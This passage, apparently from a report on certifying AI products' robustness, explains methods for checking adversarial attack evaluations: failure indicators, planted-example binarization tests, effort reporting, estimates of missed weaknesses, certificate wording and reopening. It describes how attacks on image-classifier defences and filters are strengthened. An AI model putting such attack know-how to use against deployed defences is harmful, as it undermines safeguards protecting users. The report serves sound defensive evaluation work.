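| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving noticeably at the end | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a surrogate but not the real defence | Attack a closer approximation of the whole defence |
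| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on pixel changes | Change the loss |

For incomplete optimisation, the program records the lowest loss reached so far, $\hat L^{(i)}$, after each step $i$. (In this set-up, a lower loss is better for the attacker.) After $n$ steps, it calculates

$$D=\frac{\hat L^{(n-10)}-\hat L^{(n)}}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}},$$

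which is the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. The indicator triggers if $D$ is at least 1%. If the lowest loss fell from 5 to 1 over the whole run, and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten steps, $D$ would be $0.2/4$, or 5%, and the attack should continue.

Silent success is an ordinary programming error, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. A reviewer who saw only the settings and the final score could not detect it.

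Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven published defences, most of which had original evaluations that other researchers had already shown to be wrong. They repeated each evaluation on 100 images, checked which indicators triggered, and repaired the attack accordingly.

| Defence | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
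| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 3% |

At least one indicator triggered for every original attack. None triggered for the two control models, an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%. On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still triggered for some images after the attack was repaired, which correctly suggested that the measured accuracy of 9% was too high. Tramèr and colleagues had averaged over ten times as many copies of each image and brought the accuracy of similar networks close to zero.

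The indicators are harder to interpret for models without a known flaw. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD, the attack with automatic step sizes from AutoAttack, on six more recent models from leading venues. Even with no limit on pixel changes, it failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But an indicator doesn't measure how far a score is wrong, so a triggered indicator is a good reason to keep attacking but not to refuse a certificate. The unlimited attack failed on all ten images for a defence by Stutz and colleagues that had kept 90% accuracy, and the automated search by Yao and colleagues reduced the score of a detector from Stutz's team to 26.87%. The same search lowered the scores of five leading RobustBench models by no more than 0.08 points.

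A certifier can't treat an evaluation as passing just because none of the six indicators is triggered. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that none are left. Some repairs also need an expert, because choosing a better loss or surrogate is most of the work of designing an adaptive attack.

### Planting examples that the attack should find

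The binarization test by Zimmermann and colleagues works for any attack, including one that uses no gradients. It changes the model so that every test image has an adversarial example, then measures how often the attack finds one.

Most image classifiers convert an image into a list of features, and a final layer converts these into a score for each class. The tester keeps the feature extractor, $f^*$, and replaces the final layer. For each test image, the tester:

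1. makes many random alterations that are well within the permitted limit, and at least one that is exactly at the limit;
2. trains a new final layer, $g$, to put the original image and the smaller alterations in one class and the larger alterations in another;
3. checks that $g$ sorts all of them correctly, and skips the image if it doesn't;
4. runs the original attack on the new two-class model, $h=g\circ f^*$.

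The larger alterations are all permitted, and $h$ classifies them differently from the original image, so they are adversarial examples. An attack that can't find any of them probably can't find adversarial examples for the real model either. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The planted examples mustn't be too easy to find. To check this, the tester also runs a random search over alterations, with about as many attempts as the attack makes. If random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is thorough. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. A laboratory could abuse this by making the test so easy that any attack would pass, so the record should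 include the random search score.

Defences with a detector need two tests. In the first, the attack must find planted examples that get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because a detector tuned for the original task may rarely reject anything in the new one. The second test therefore requires the attack to find planted examples that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

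Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. The low scores on the other two led to new discoveries. The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence found a planted example for only 4% of images. The code showed that some internal statistics kept changing during the attack when they should have stayed fixed. With this fixed and the steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score, and it cut the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

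The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack did not target the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack program was sound, but its users gave it the model's own answer for each image instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the two-class model it uses makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder. The improved attacks on four defences broke them but still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks were possible.

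Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that an attack is too weak to support a certificate, but passing it is only a minimum requirement. The test needs changes for models with an unusual final layer, which may be impossible for some types. It has no direct equivalent for language models, though a laboratory could disable one rule of a filter in a copy of the product and check whether its automated attack finds the gap.

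### Measuring effort

Buyers of ordinary security tests already ask about effort. Google's *Penetration Testing Guidelines* require vendors to base the planned person-days on the number and scale of the systems, from a few days for a small test to several weeks for a large one.

The total expert time spent on an assessment can be misleading, because experts spend much of it on work other than attacking. Carlini and colleagues mention that rebuilding the defences for the 2018 survey by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took five times as long as evaluating them. At that ratio, a 30-day assessment would include only five days of attacks. Laboratories should therefore report separate figures for the time spent getting the product to run, studying it, designing attacks and checking results. They should also report the amount of computation and the number of queries, since an attack can run all weekend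 with almost no expert time.

When an attack succeeds, the hours it took are a rough measure of how hard the product is to break. A failed search is harder to interpret. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour and takes $\mu$ hours on average to succeed, the chance that it finds nothing in $T$ hours is $e^{-T/\mu}$. This equals 5% when $\mu$ is about $T/3$, so a failed search of 200 hours is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of 67 hours. Such a search doesn't show a buyer that attackers would need more than 200 hours.

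When the attack last made progress also matters. For example, two products might each have a pass mark of 46% and be attacked for 20 days. The first product's accuracy falls to 50% by day 5 and 49% by day 10, then stays there. The second's falls to 58%, then 53%, and reaches 47% on day 19. Both pass, but the team attacking the second product was still making progress when it stopped. A certifier would have good reason to pay for another week or two, just as one might double the number of steps in an automated attack to see whether accuracy falls further.

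### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams attack the same product separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose that team A finds 6 weaknesses, team B finds 5, and 3 are the same. Team B found half of team A's weaknesses. If it also found half of all the weaknesses in the product, its 5 findings imply a total of 10. In general, for $n_A$ and $n_B$ findings with $m$ in common, the estimate is

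$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{6\times5}{3}=10.$$

The teams found $6+5-3=8$ different weaknesses between them, so about 2 remain unseen.

This assumes that a weakness found by team A is no more likely than any other to be found by team B. The assumption often fails, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others and experts read the same papers. Suppose that a product has 30 weaknesses. Each team has a 60% chance of finding each of 10 easy ones, and a 5% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each team will find 7, with 3.65 in common. Putting these averages into the formula gives an estimated total of about 13, less than half the true number. If the teams instead divide up the work, for instance with one attacking the classifier and the other the detector, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high.

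The estimate is unstable when the numbers are small, even if the assumption holds. If the same teams had 2 findings in common instead of 3, the estimated total would be 15, with 6 unseen. The count also depends on what the teams treat as one weakness. A hundred altered images may all exploit the same masked gradient, so someone has to group the findings by cause before comparing the lists.

If neither team finds anything, the formula gives no estimate. That limits its use for certification, because a product that passes may have no serious findings to count. The formula could still help with minor weaknesses, or with flaws the supplier repaired during the assessment. A high estimate of undiscovered flaws would be a reason to bring in a third team, but a low one wouldn't prove the product is nearly free of flaws.

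### A truthful certificate

A certificate can't truthfully describe a product as "robust against adversarial attacks" because experts failed to break it. It can describe what they did. For an invented image classifier, the sentence might read:

> Two attackers from Laboratory L spent 40 person-days and 2,000 GPU-hours attacking Classifier C version 3.2 from 1 to 26 February 2027. They had its weights, code and documentation. They found no attack that reduced its accuracy on the 1,000 registered test images below 46% while changing pixel values by at most 8.

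Every part of the sentence limits the claim. A buyer might apply the result to a later model if the version number were missing. The claim would be false without the limit of 8, since a large enough change defeats any classifier. The words "found no attack" matter most, because "no attack exists" would require a mathematical proof. For an agent, the certificate would also have to state the attacker's goals, the tools the agent could use and the number of attempts at each attack.

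The certificate should give the lowest accuracy reached, such as 49.2%, next to the pass mark, and label it "lowest measured accuracy" because the true robust accuracy may be lower. If the scheme scores the effort an attack needs (its attack potential), the certificate could also state the level of attacker that the laboratory tried to imitate.

Most buyers won't read all of this, and a supplier's advertisement may shorten it to "certified secure". A scheme could prevent that by approving a short form, such as "withstood 40 person-days of expert attack, February 2027", and requiring suppliers to link it to the full sentence.

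### What to publish and when to reopen the certificate

The certifier can publish the certificate, the threat model, the amount and type of effort, the kinds of attack tried, and the results of the checks on those attacks. None of this should help an attacker much. The supplier's weights, code and design documents would normally stay confidential, as would working attacks on weaknesses the supplier hasn't fixed. Under Common Criteria, evaluators send their reports to the authority and may have to remove sensitive material before even the sponsor sees them.

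Carlini and colleagues strongly recommend releasing code and trained models, because outsiders can notice subtle errors in even careful evaluations. Few commercial suppliers would agree to this. A certification scheme could instead give the complete record to a second laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the attack programs once they no longer threaten a product in use. Tramèr and colleagues similarly contacted the developers of the defences first, offering them code or adversarial examples, before releasing the code for all their attacks.

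The laboratory must also keep enough material to repeat the work. Common Criteria evaluators may return, archive or destroy the evidence when they finish. For an AI product, someone should keep the exact model, the test inputs and all the attack programs for as long as the certificate is valid, or nobody will be able to investigate a later complaint.

An update to the model or its defence should reopen the certificate. The laboratory can begin by rerunning the saved attacks. If one now succeeds, the certifier should suspend the certificate. If they all fail, the new version may be robust, or the attacks may no longer suit it because the experts designed them for the old version. Repeating the binarization test would help to show which explanation is right. If the best attack found 98% of the planted examples in the old version but only 60% in the new one, the experts need to design a new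 attack.

When a new attack is published, the certifier should search its records for certified products with similar components. It then needs to retest those products by a set date, and a public register could list their certificates as under review in the meantime. An error in an attack tool should also lead to a search and retest. When Pintor and colleagues found silent success in four popular libraries, a certifier with good records could have looked up every certificate that relied on the faulty code and rerun those attacks.

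The product's use can also change while its model stays the same. If a supplier lets an email agent make payments, attackers have a new goal that the original experts never tried to achieve.

Certificates should also expire even if none of these things has happened, because attackers' tools keep improving and the product may not have been tested against the newer ones. Google accepts only penetration tests from the past 12 months, whereas certificates under the AI Act can last four or five years. A scheme could keep the longer period for the rest of the assessment and require a new attack every year.
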